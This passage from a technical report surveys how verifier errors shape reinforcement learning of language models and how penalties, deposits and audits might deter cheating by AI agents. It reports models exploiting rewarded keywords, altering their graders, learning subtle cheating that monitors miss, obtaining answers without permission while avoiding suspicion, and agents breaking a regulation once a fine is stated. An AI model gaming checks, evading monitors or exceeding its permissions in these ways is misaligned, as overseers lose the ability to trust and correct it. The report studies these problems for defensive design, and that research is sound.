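When a verifier misses faults at random, it rewards a different kind of bad answer each time, so the model doesn't learn to favour any one kind for long. But if the verifier passes every answer with a certain feature, each pass pushes the model towards that feature.

### How a rewarded feature spreads

Suppose a share x of a model's attempts use a shortcut, which passes the verifier at rate a, while honest attempts pass at rate h. The overall pass rate is q = xa + (1 − x)h. Under GRPO with large groups, the average advantage of a shortcut is

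$$\frac{a-q}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-x)(a-h)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, as before. Multiplying this by x gives the rate at which the shortcut spreads, apart from a constant k that depends on the training settings:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = k\,x(1-x)\,\frac{a-h}{\sigma}$$

Biologists use this *replicator equation* to describe how a successful gene variant spreads through a population. Here, it means a shortcut spreads if it passes more often than honest work (a > h) and fades if it passes less often. For example, suppose a keyword guarantees a pass and appears in 5% of answers, while other answers pass 20% of the time. Answers with the keyword then have an average advantage of +1.78, and the others have −0.09.

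The starting share also matters. If a, h and σ stayed constant, a shortcut that began in 0.1% of attempts would take about three times as long to reach half of them as one that began in 10%. In the meantime, the model may get good enough at the task for honest work to catch up. (Rad and colleagues' equation for bad answers squares the factor corresponding to x(1 − x), which would slow rare shortcuts even more.)

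Two reports from November 2026 suggest that this is a fair description of real training. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, developers used how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning, and how large an advantage the reward gave it, to predict how it would change. They fitted the learning constant on a single run, and the predicted reward gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* describes a simulated model with a trait that had no effect on its reward. The trait spread when it tended to accompany good answers and declined when it tended to accompany bad ones, but it couldn't spread if no answer had it to begin with.

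As a shortcut spreads, the verifier's error rate rises. If 1% of wrong answers contain the keyword and the verifier makes no other errors, β is 0.01 and an audit before training would give J = 0.99. Once every answer contains the keyword, β is 1 and J is 0. All answers then earn the same reward, so the model stops learning no matter how many are wrong.

### The arithmetic experiments

Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums perfectly, so the experimenters could add chosen errors to the verifier and still measure how often the model was actually correct. They chose a difficulty at which the models got about a fifth of the sums right before training. Each run had 500 updates, and each update used 64 new questions with four answers per question. The table shows the share of correct answers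 the models gave to 500 fresh test questions.

| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting symbol | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
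| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into *delay*, *plateau* and *collapse*. Random errors and the formatting error mostly delayed learning. With the formatting error, the model first stopped using the symbol and then learned from correct verdicts. When the verifier rejected half of OLMo's correct answers at random, OLMo was still well behind at the end of training, so a delay can leave a model weaker if training stops at a fixed point.

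Accepting near misses made training plateau. Within about 50 updates, β had risen to almost 1, so nearly every answer earned the reward and there was little pressure on the model to become more exact. Training also plateaued with the "Certainly" error. The trained Qwen model could still find the right answers but hadn't become reliable. It solved 90.0% of the questions at least once in 16 attempts, almost as many as the model trained on correct verdicts (91.0%), but it gave a correct answer only 64.3% of the time.

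With "python", Qwen's accuracy fell from 20.6% before training to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under correct verdicts. It solved only 4.0% of questions within 16 attempts, whereas the untrained model had solved 86.2%, so training had destroyed an ability the model already had.

The models adapted their answers to the rewarded word. When the word was "Certainly", they opened with it and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. When it was "python", they wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. They could not run the program, so the output was usually wrong.

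The same three patterns appeared with other random seeds, with two other training methods and in a 32-billion-parameter model. An instruction-tuned model (one already trained to follow instructions) behaved differently in some cases. It never wrote "python" during training, so that error did not harm it. When the verifier accepted near misses, the model usually collapsed instead of levelling off.

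### What decides between a plateau and a collapse

To explain why the two words had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues define a feature's *conditional advantage*. They take all the answers that contain the feature and average the advantages that a perfect verifier would have given them:

$$C = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n}{n}$$

Here n is the number of answers with the feature, and a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>n</sub> are their advantages under correct verdicts. C is positive if answers with the feature are right more often than average. For example, if a model is right 20% of the time overall and 30% of the time when it uses a certain phrase, C is about (0.30 − 0.20)/0.40 = +0.25 in large groups.

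They then chose 51 three-word phrases, each found in 5–15% of the untrained OLMo model's answers, and trained a separate copy of the model on a verifier that accepted any answer containing one of them. These four cases are typical:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | C | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
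| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Rewarding phrases that correlated with good answers led to a plateau, whether the phrases were common or fairly rare. Rewarding a common phrase that correlated with bad answers led to collapse, because the phrase spread and displaced behaviour that produced right answers. For example, rewarding "reason step by" made the model repeat its instructions and never reach an answer. Rewarding a rare phrase that correlated with bad answers did little harm, because the phrase disappeared as the model improved.

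The replicator equation doesn't fully explain that last case. "Let me verify" always earned a pass, so under the equation it should never have become less common. Presumably the model was also learning a general way of getting sums right that seldom included the phrase.

The equation does help explain what happened when the verifier's error occurred only some of the time. When the verifier accepted 80% of "python" answers, neither model collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about 100 updates. At 50%, neither model exploited the error, and training was only slightly slower than normal. Answers with invented output are almost always wrong, so about half of them pass in this case, and honest answers soon pass more often.

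Some features are also hard for a model to learn to produce. When the verifier accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range, β usually stayed below 0.3 and learning was only delayed. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct value did more damage than accepting them on both sides, especially to OLMo, even though the one-sided verifier made fewer errors at the start. The one-sided error probably taught the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. β at the start of training is therefore a poor guide to how much harm an error will do.

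These experiments used one kind of arithmetic and errors designed by the experimenters, but models have also exploited errors that AI judges make naturally. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to accept stock opening phrases. After a model was trained on this judge's verdicts, 94.26% of its outputs consisted of a single such phrase. In another study, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers. When a third team deliberately gave judges eight biases, models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps but never exploited the other two.

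A model that has already seen examples of a shortcut may use it often enough for reinforcement learning to reinforce it. In another study in the survey, six models first learned from examples, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance then collapsed. Two of eight models without this earlier training also learned to cheat, but their performance only levelled off.

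### When leaky tests change little

A verifier can miss some faults throughout training without the agent learning to exploit them. Zhang showed this by training two groups of five copies each of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small coding model, for 400 steps on the same 250 short Python tasks. One group earned its reward by passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other by passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance.

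The leaky tests added 8.37 points to the training reward. On 292 other tasks, which Zhang scored with the stricter tests for both groups, the models trained with the leaky tests scored only 0.20 points lower than those trained with the stricter tests. The 90% interval runs from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. Both groups scored higher than the untrained model, so their similar scores don't mean that training failed in both.

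The main model showed no sign of learning to exploit the leaks. The share of its rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within the noise. The share did not grow in two other small models either. Zhang inspected all 2,821 of the main model's failing programs and found that only 48% were definitely wrong. Many of the others failed because the stricter tests had faults.

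The replicator equation gives a reason for this. Wrong programs that pass the leaky tests earn the same reward as correct ones, so they have the same advantage and training doesn't change the ratio between them. Training favours wrong programs over correct ones only in groups that contain no correct program. Zhang found that in about 12% of groups where at least one program passed, the stricter tests rejected every passing program.

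There was also no single trick for exploiting the leaks across tasks, whereas writing "python" worked on every sum. On the task with the most wrong passes, all 55 wrong programs were different. The untrained model already produced most of the same wrong outputs, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching new ones.

This result may not hold for more capable models, which could find shortcuts that work across tasks. It may also hide damage on some tasks. On the 47 test tasks whose original tests were known to leak, the copies trained on leaky tests were 1.6 points behind, but most of that gap came from five tasks and it did not clearly appear in the other two models. Gupta and Joshi report that exploitation grew during training when a weak judge graded medical answers against a rubric, with the undeserved share of newly credited criteria rising from 39% to 65%.

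### How wrongful penalties lead to gaming

A wrongful penalty pushes a model to change whatever feature of its answers triggered the penalty. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case, a verifier that rejected every answer in English. At first α was close to 1, but the models soon found ways around the verifier. Qwen answered in Chinese and then learned arithmetic almost normally. OLMo filled its answers with repetitive English words, which caused the language-identification program to misclassify them. Gupta and Joshi mention a milder case in which models added an empty answer box to satisfy the checking library Math-Verify.

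These changes leave the mathematics intact, but an answer in Chinese or padded with repeated words is worse for a user who asked in English, and the intended reward would not have favoured it. A user may not mind an extra box. The two kinds of error can also interact. When Egashira and colleagues combined the rejection of English with the acceptance of "Certainly", Qwen never exploited the second error because it was writing in Chinese. OLMo collapsed completely, which neither error had caused alone.

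Wrongful penalties can also make outright cheating more attractive by lowering the pass rate of honest work. Suppose a coding agent's honest patches are correct 80% of the time and a shortcut passes the tests 70% of the time. Honest work passes more often if the verifier accepts every correct patch. But if the verifier rejects more than 12.5% of correct patches, honest work passes less than 70% of the time, and the agent starts to use the shortcut more often.

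Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested whether models turn to cheating when honest solutions earn little reward. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. The models were allowed to alter the program that graded them, but nobody told them to do so. In all five runs of each model, early attempts to cheat mostly failed, and after about ten steps the models turned to honest solutions. But they could solve few of the problems, and from about step 25 they went back to cheating and succeeded. Gupta and Joshi report that the final Phi model cheated in 99.9% of attempts when it had access to the grader and solved only 1.2% of test problems when it didn't.

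Wu and Tang then changed how much reward the models could get honestly. When the problems were easier, Phi kept solving them and never returned to cheating, but the weaker Llama model still did. They also capped how many correct solutions could influence each update, lowering the cap from 50 to 10. The lower the cap, the sooner both models went back to cheating.

The limit is a better test than the easier problems because it leaves the task unchanged. It resembles a verifier that fails to credit some correct solutions, though a real wrongful rejection would also push the model away from those solutions. Wu and Tang's grader judged honest work correctly, so extending their result from scarce reward to wrongful penalties is an inference. A direct test would give copies of a model the same opportunity to cheat and vary only α.

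### Penalties that leave unflagged misbehaviour

A penalty doesn't necessarily eliminate cheating, because a monitor detects some kinds better than others. The deterrence condition f > g/J therefore applies to each kind separately. In the following calculation, honest attempts pass the tests 60% of the time and cheating of any kind passes 90% of the time, so g is 0.3. The monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts.

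| Kind of attempt | Monitor flags | J | f must exceed | Average score with f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5% | – | – | 0.55 |
| Obvious cheating | 80% | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Subtle cheating | 10% | 0.05 | 6 | 0.80 |

With a penalty of 1, training removes obvious cheating but reinforces subtle cheating if the model sometimes tries it. If a model went from always cheating in obvious ways to always cheating in subtle ways, the share of flagged runs would fall from 80% to 10%, and the developer might think the problem was nearly solved. If the monitor flagged honest attempts as often as subtle cheating, J would be zero and no penalty would help.

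The evidence that better verifiers select for errors that are harder to notice is less direct than the evidence for simple exploitation. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models exploited judges that graded without reasoning first, whatever the judges' size. When the researchers trained models with judges that did reason, the models' outputs scored well even with the stronger judge used to check for cheating, but only because they fooled that judge too.

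A model can retain the ability to cheat even when its visible cheating declines. Zhang cites work by Beigi and colleagues in which a model's cheating fell to 3% under correct rewards, although it could still cheat. Højmark and colleagues mention a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos that obtained the correct answers without permission and took steps to avoid looking suspicious. These examples don't show that a penalty caused concealment, but they do show why a monitor's flags don't reliably measure how much cheating remains.

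### Models that learn to follow the grader

Each shortcut described so far depends on a particular error, so it stops working when a developer fixes that error. A model that works out what its grader rewards could find a new shortcut after every fix. Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour changes with its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In their promise-breaking experiment, those beliefs influenced a late version of o3 much more than an early one.

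In that experiment, the late version broke its promise in most cases even before the experimenters changed its beliefs, so documents about a grader that rewards completion had little effect. The large difference came from documents about a grader that rewards honesty. The late version's honesty therefore seemed to depend heavily on whether it expected honesty to be rewarded.

Højmark and colleagues trained these beliefs into the model because a capable model may disbelieve an odd instruction in a prompt, or recognise it as a test. They used the same method with harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use double quotes, and told the models that the grader preferred one style and users or developers another. Later versions of o3 chose the grader's preferred style more often than earlier ones, on average across 14 coding evaluations. The models' preferences changed comparatively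 little during training when neither party was the grader, so they weren't simply becoming more responsive to any authority.

Learning to cheat had a similar effect. The experimenters tested a copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Changing the copy's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. This suggests that exploiting one verifier's errors can make a model more responsive to graders in general.

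*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers an explanation of why such traits spread. It introduces a mathematical framework for separating the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

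If training is divided equally among 100 environments, each with its own shortcut, any one shortcut can earn reward in only 1% of the updates. Reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader rewards, can earn it in all of them. *Physics of RL*, a post that presents a toy model of this process, finds that sufficiently varied training lets reward-seeking take over even if it is very rare at the start, though the rarer it is, the more variety is needed.

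There is also some evidence against a general trend. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated Højmark and colleagues' method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, but a single replication can't establish that. For now, the evidence that ordinary training makes models more reward-seeking comes mainly from one run of o3 that included no safety training.

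### How often current models cheat

Published rates of cheating vary widely, depending on the task and how easy it is to cheat. The broadest comparison in Gupta and Joshi's survey, which covers work up to September 2026, tested 13 frontier models on tool-use tasks graded by scripts. The models exploited the grader at rates between 0% and 22.3%.

Agents exploit verifier errors more often when a shortcut is easier than the task. In one set of logic puzzles, models had to find a general rule, but the verifier checked only whether they had labelled the examples correctly. On up to 74% of hard tasks, one model listed labels instead of finding the rule. Models took such shortcuts more often with longer reinforcement learning and when they spent more effort on reasoning.

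An older comparison also suggests that reinforcement learning makes cheating more likely. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the grader in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. The paper treats this difference as suggestive because both models come from the same family.

Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 acted to please the grader in 39–42% of transcripts and mentioned it in their reasoning in 30–32%. The tests were designed to reveal reward-seeking in models without safety training, so these figures are a poor estimate for released products. Even the lower rates come mostly from tasks chosen because cheating was possible, and may overstate how often agents cheat in everyday work. But every rate counts only the cheating that researchers detected.

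## Deposits, fines and audits for deployed agents

Once a model is deployed, verdicts on its work usually stop changing the model. A fine then affects behaviour only if the agent or its operator expects it and has something to lose. An anonymous operator can leave without paying, so some digital networks take a deposit before work starts.

### Deposits that software takes away

A blockchain network keeps a shared record of transactions without a central company. On *proof-of-stake* networks, computers called validators propose and approve new entries, and their operators lock up tokens as a deposit. If a validator breaks certain rules, the network's software takes part of the deposit as a penalty, called *slashing*. Alston, Bugge and Lehr (2025), in *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks*, surveyed these penalties, mainly on the largest networks.

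A validator can trigger a penalty by signing two blocks (batches of transactions) for the same position, by approving conflicting versions of the record, by leaving transactions out of a block, or by going offline. Signing two blocks usually brings a larger penalty than going offline because it could be part of an attack, whereas one offline validator does little harm. Of the 75 networks that take a percentage of the deposit for double signing, 63 take 4–6%. For downtime, 65 of 79 take at most 0.25%.

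A validator that signs twice pays a penalty even if the cause was a software fault or an operator's mistake. Alston and colleagues note that a rule punishing only malice would penalise some honest validators and miss some attackers, because attackers would disguise their intentions. Some networks, including Ethereum, instead increase the penalty when many validators offend at about the same time, since that is more dangerous and may indicate collusion. One weakness is that a bug in widely used software could look like collusion.

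Companies that run validators for other people have responded by building safeguards against accidental violations, and some advertise that they have never lost a deposit.

A network can't take more than the deposit, and it must hold the deposit long enough to detect an offence. Withdrawal delays in the survey range from zero to 28 days. Expulsion adds less to the penalty than it seems to, because an expelled operator can return under a new identity.

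### From protocol breaches to open-ended tasks

Alston and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for networks in which AI agents trade and make decisions for different owners. Each agent would pursue its owner's goals, but all would face automatic penalties announced in advance. They add that the threat of losing a deposit won't affect an agent's behaviour unless its objective includes the loss. The idea is still a proposal, although one AI agent has already accumulated enough cryptocurrency to become an Ethereum validator.

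Two conflicting signatures prove a breach of protocol, but there is no comparable proof that an investment agent behaved badly. In one example, an agent sees a very profitable bet against a share price, but the bet might reduce the value of its owner's other investments or create legal liability. Nobody can write rules for every such case in advance, so the agent needs some discretion. This makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the agent broke a rule or made a reasonable decision that turned out badly. One network in the survey lets human judges propose penalties and decide their size.

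Suppose an operator can gain 100 by letting its agent skip the work, and the verifier errs as often as the language-model judge did on MATH-500 (α = 0.16, J = 0.50). Under the condition f > g/J, the deposit would have to exceed 200, and an honest operator would lose about 32 per task on average to mistaken penalties. Operators who earn less than that from a task would do better to leave.

### How many submissions to audit

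Checking every task may be too expensive. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) calculate how often a firm should check. *Strategic classification* is the study of people who change what a decision-maker sees in order to be accepted, such as loan applicants who inflate their income.

In the simplest version of the model, a share q of applicants are qualified, and the rest can be accepted only by faking evidence at a cost c. Acceptance is worth u, and not applying is worth 0. A flagged applicant ends up Δ worse off than an accepted one, counting the lost u and any fine. The firm audits a share p of applications. An audit catches every fake but also wrongly flags honest applicants at rate α.

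Faking is worth u − c − pΔ on average, so it stops paying when the audit rate reaches

$$p_g = \frac{u-c}{\Delta}$$

An honest application is worth u − αpΔ, so qualified applicants withdraw when the audit rate rises above

$$p_q = \frac{u}{\alpha\Delta}$$

The second threshold is always higher than the first. It is below 1 only if αΔ > u, so qualified applicants withdraw only when the average loss from a guaranteed audit would exceed the value of acceptance.

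As in Kaplow's model, wrongful penalties don't weaken deterrence here. The first threshold doesn't depend on α, because an unqualified applicant's alternative to faking is to stay away.

Suppose 60% of the operators in a market have agents that can do a job. An accepted submission pays 10, and faking test results costs 2. A flagged operator loses the payment and a deposit of 40, so Δ = 10 + 40 = 50. With α = 0.25, the thresholds are 8/50 = 0.16 and 10/12.5 = 0.80. Accuracy is the share of operators that the market treats correctly, by accepting the capable ones and not accepting the others.

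| Share audited | Incapable operators | Capable operators | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | all fake, none caught | all accepted | 60.0% |
| 15% | all fake, 15% caught | 3.75% wrongly flagged | 63.8% |
| 16% | stay away | 4% wrongly flagged | 97.6% |
| 50% | stay away | 12.5% wrongly flagged | 92.5% |
| 80% | stay away | 20% wrongly flagged | 88.0% |
| above 80% | stay away | withdraw | 40.0% |

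Accuracy jumps at 16% because all the remaining fakers stop faking together. After that, further audits can only flag honest operators.

For the first threshold to be the best audit rate, accuracy there must also be higher than with no audits at all:

$$1 - q\alpha p_g > q$$

In the example, 0.976 is well above 0.6. But if 97% of operators were capable, auditing nobody would give 97% accuracy, compared with 96.1% at the first threshold.

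The jump is so sharp because all fakers have the same costs and stakes. If stakes vary, fakers with less to lose continue at audit rates that deter the others, and Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that the firm may do best to tolerate them. In their simulation with varied applicants, the best audit rate was still intermediate.

A smaller deposit requires more audits. With no deposit in the example, Δ is only 10, and the market has to audit 80% of submissions to stop the faking. It then wrongly flags 20% of capable operators, who lose 10 each. With the deposit, it wrongly flags 4%, who lose 50 each. The average loss per capable operator is 2 either way. A firm that ignores the harm to operators it wrongly flags prefers the large deposit because it needs fewer audits and produces fewer wrongful flags. But if one loss of 50 is worse than five losses of 10, a smaller deposit with more audits may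 be better for society.

The auditor may also need an incentive. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) models an auditor that gains a reward for each violation it catches and loses some for each audit and each false alarm. If it gains 10 per violation caught and loses 1 per audit and 2 per false alarm, auditing is worthwhile only when more than a quarter of audits find a violation. An auditor with these incentives would stop checking if deterrence pushed violations below that rate.

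### A scheme that never penalises the truthful

*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) requires that a truthful agent never receive less than it deserves, even if others lie. Its example is a home exam in which students report their own scores and the examiner can retest a few of them. An AI agent could similarly report how well it can do a task.

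Each agent has a competence t between 0 and 1 and wants the highest grade it can get. The examiner chooses a cutoff γ and a lowest possible grade, −ξ. An agent that reports γ or less receives γ without an audit. One that reports a higher value receives the grade it reported, unless an audit shows the report to be false, in which case it receives −ξ. The probability of an audit for a report r above the cutoff is

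$$\frac{r-\gamma}{r+\xi}$$

An agent caught lying loses r + ξ compared with the grade it claimed. Multiplying this by the audit probability gives an average loss of r − γ, so a false report earns γ on average. An agent can always get γ without lying, and an agent with a competence above γ gets more by telling the truth.

With a cutoff of γ = 0.5 and no negative grades, the examiner audits 37.5% of agents that report 0.8. Allowing grades as low as −1 reduces this to 16.7%. However, agents with a competence below 0.5 still receive a grade of 0.5. A higher cutoff reduces audits but gives more agents a grade above their competence, and Meir and colleagues prove that no scheme satisfying their requirements offers a better trade-off. For the distribution of scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, auditing 20% of students keeps the average excess of grade over competence below 0.05 without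 negative grades.

These results depend on audits revealing the truth. This report's own calculation illustrates what happens when they make mistakes. Suppose an audit wrongly contradicts a true report with probability α and wrongly confirms a false one with probability β. A truthful agent whose competence t is above the cutoff γ then averages γ + (1 − α)(t − γ), which is less than the t it would get if audits made no errors. An agent that falsely claims a competence of 1 averages γ + β(1 − γ). With γ = 0.5 and both error rates at 0.2, an agent with a competence of 0.6 averages 0.58 if it is truthful and 0.60 if it claims 1. Every agent with a competence below 0.625 does better by claiming 1.

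Meir and colleagues consider a different kind of noise, in which a retest gives a score s that varies around the agent's true competence. They weaken their guarantee so that truthful agents receive at least what they deserve on average, but not every time. In their simplest scheme, an agent that reports r faces an audit with probability r. It receives r + 1/4 if there is no audit and 2s − 3/4 if there is one. Its average grade is

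$$\tfrac14 + 2tr - r^2$$

which is highest when r = t, so the truth is still the best report. A truthful agent with a competence of 0.8 averages 0.89, but if it scores only 0.3 on a retest, it receives −0.15.

The scheme also audits many agents, half of them if competence is spread evenly from 0 to 1. More elaborate versions reduce the overpayment, but they still need negative grades. Meir and colleagues conjecture that without negative grades, no scheme can beat a mixture of auditing everyone and giving everyone full marks. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) also lists noisy verification as an open problem for its audit policies.

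### Do language models respond to stated penalties?

There is little evidence about how language models respond to announced fines, and what exists suggests that wording matters a great deal. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, made twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation required certified suppliers for large purchases. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved the company $2,400. The prompt mentioned either no fine or one of these:

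| Fine | Chance of an audit, as described | Chance at which the average fine equals the saving |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | unlikely | 100% |
| $4,800 | possible | 50% |
| $7,200 | likely | 33% |

When the prompt said the regulation "requires" certified suppliers, Gemini 3 Flash complied in every run if no fine was stated, in 34% of runs with the small fine, and in every run with the large fine. Gemma 4 31B's compliance fell from 100% to 48% when the prompt added the small fine. Five other models complied in every run with or without the small fine.

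Okamoto and colleagues conclude that a stated fine can turn a prohibition into a price. They compare this with Gneezy and Rustichini's study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. But the prompt with the small fine also described an audit as unlikely. A model that had assumed strict enforcement would have reason to comply less after reading this, even if it had always treated the rule as a matter of costs and benefits. Pairing the small fine with a guaranteed audit would help separate the two explanations.

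Changing the wording alone could have a similar effect. When the prompt mentioned no fine and said only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases, Gemini complied in 40% of runs and Gemma in 32%. Grok 4.1 Fast complied in 8% of runs with this milder wording and the small fine, but in 92% when the prompt added that another company had been fined. When the user instead said the purchase was urgent, none of the twelve models complied in more than 9% of runs.

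The experiment can't show whether models respond more to the size of a fine or to its probability, because the two rose together and the prompts described the probability only in words. Each combination had at most 25 usable runs, so small differences mean little. The fine also fell on the company, so the models were weighing its costs rather than their own.

Models may also struggle to work out what an audit policy implies. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose from a list of reports, some truthful and some not. When the list included each report's expected payoff, they almost always chose the one with the highest payoff. When they had only a description of the audit policy, they chose the truthful report much less often. This may help explain why, in *Honesty over Accuracy*, frontier models hardly reacted to an error penalty announced in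 a prompt.

There seems to be no published experiment that varies a stated fine and a stated audit probability separately, or one that tells models how often the verifier penalises compliant behaviour. The closest comparison comes from training, where models experience fines but don't read about them. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained a small model on scores from an unreliable reward model (a model that rates answers). A more accurate reward model audited some of the answers, replaced their scores and imposed a fine if the first score had been much too generous. The fines were ten times larger when audits were ten times rarer:

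| Share of answers audited | Relative size of fine | Judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original's |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

The audit model of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti predicts that rare audits with large fines and frequent audits with small fines deter equally well, because its applicants respond only to the average penalty. In training, frequent small fines worked better. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute part of the difference to a few heavily fined answers that dominated the updates when audits were rare. More frequent audits also exposed the model to more accurate scores, which could have improved its answers even without fines. When the researchers audited 5% of answers and imposed no fines, the judges preferred the trained model's answers 68.0% of the time.

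## Designing penalties for verifiers that err

A designer who can't remove a verifier's errors can still decide how much evidence to require before a penalty and how training should use verdicts that may be wrong.

### How much evidence a penalty should require

Many monitors give each action a suspicion score, and the designer sets the threshold above which an action incurs a penalty. Raising the threshold lowers α and raises β. The numerical examples in this part are original calculations, not published results.

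Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for acceptable acts and 2 for faulty ones. Breaking the rule gains the agent g = 10. The condition f > g/J then gives the smallest penalty f that deters at each threshold, and a compliant agent loses αf on average at that penalty.

| Threshold | α | β | J | Penalty needed | Average loss from complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
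| 1.0 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.683 | 14.6 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.067 | 0.309 | 0.625 | 16.0 | 1.1 |
| 2.0 | 0.023 | 0.500 | 0.477 | 21.0 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.006 | 0.691 | 0.302 | 33.1 | 0.2 |
| 3.0 | 0.001 | 0.841 | 0.157 | 63.6 | 0.1 |

A threshold of 1 gives the highest J and needs the smallest penalty, but it is hard on compliant agents. Substituting f = g/J into αf shows why:

$$\alpha f = \frac{g}{\dfrac{1-\beta}{\alpha} - 1}$$

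A faulty act is (1 − β)/α times as likely to be penalised as an acceptable one. This ratio is 5.3 at a threshold of 1 and 22 at a threshold of 2, so penalties are much more selective for violations at the higher threshold.

The very large and very rare penalties that this seems to favour soon run into practical limits. One is that an agent can't lose more than it has at stake. With a deposit of 30, a threshold of 2 still deters violations. At a threshold of 2.5, breaking the rule is worth 10 − 0.31 × 30 = 0.7 on average and complying is worth −0.2, so the agent breaks the rule. If the deposit is below 14.6, no threshold deters violations.

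Risk aversion can also reverse the advantage of a higher threshold. Suppose the designer sets the penalties in the table to deter risk-neutral agents, but one honest agent is so risk-averse that it would pay 6.2 to avoid an even chance of losing 10 (its utility is −e<sup>−x/10</sup>, where x is its wealth). For this agent, the risk of a wrongful penalty is as bad as a certain loss of 4.2 at a threshold of 1, 1.5 at a threshold of 2 and 5.7 at a threshold of 3, so it may well decline the work at the highest threshold. The reversal happens because the agents differ in risk aversion. If they were all this risk-averse, a penalty of about 25 would be a sufficient deterrent at a threshold of 3, and honest agents would still gain from the higher threshold.

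In training, a large penalty can outweigh the rest of the reward signal. Suppose a model writes eight answers to one question. Four are correct and score 1, three are wrong and score 0, and one is correct but loses 20 points because a monitor flags it. GRPO gives the correct answers an advantage of +0.44, the flagged one −2.64 and the wrong ones +0.29, so the update reinforces wrong answers. With a penalty of 1, the correct answers would get +1 and the other four −1. Li and Shi avoided this problem in RLVP by normalising penalties separately from the outcome reward. Rare penalties also cause harm, because the model earns full reward for every violation the monitor misses. Consistent with this, small frequent fines worked better than large rare ones in an experiment by Wang, Du and colleagues.

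When agents can choose not to act, the designer has another reason to set the threshold and the penalty together. In Kaplow's model, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 and the penalty from 14.6 to 21 would lower αf, the expected penalty for a useful act, from 2.3 to 0.5. Agents would then resume useful acts whose value to them lies between those two figures. Raising the threshold alone would also lead to more useful acts, but to more harmful ones as well.

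In *Better that ten guilty persons escape*, Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) consider a penalty of fixed size. Png's result implies that a court should minimise α + β, which here means setting the threshold at 1, but criminal courts demand much stronger evidence. Many economists explain this by assuming that convicting the innocent is morally worse. Rizzolli and Saraceno need only assume that punishment burdens both the person punished and society. Raising the threshold slightly above 1 hardly changes the number of crimes but reduces the number of punishments, so the best threshold is above 1.

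For example, suppose the penalty is 15 and imposing it costs the designer another 5. Agents' gains from breaking the rule are spread evenly between 0 and 20, and each violation does 20 in harm. At a threshold of 1, 49% of agents break the rule, and harm and punishment together cost 19.6 per agent. A threshold of about 1.45 gives the lowest cost, 18.6, although 52% of agents then break the rule. If each violation does 100 in harm, the best threshold falls to about 1.1.

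How far this applies to AI agents depends on the resources a penalty uses. Suspending an agent wastes its work and may require a person to hear an appeal. A score of 0 in training uses almost no resources, although a wrongful 0 still distorts what the model learns. Rizzolli and Saraceno also report an argument from a 1994 article by Kaplow that costly sanctions call for a balance between accuracy, the standard of evidence and the rate of detection. A designer who can make the monitor's scores more accurate may therefore not have to accept as many missed violations.

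### Correcting the training signal

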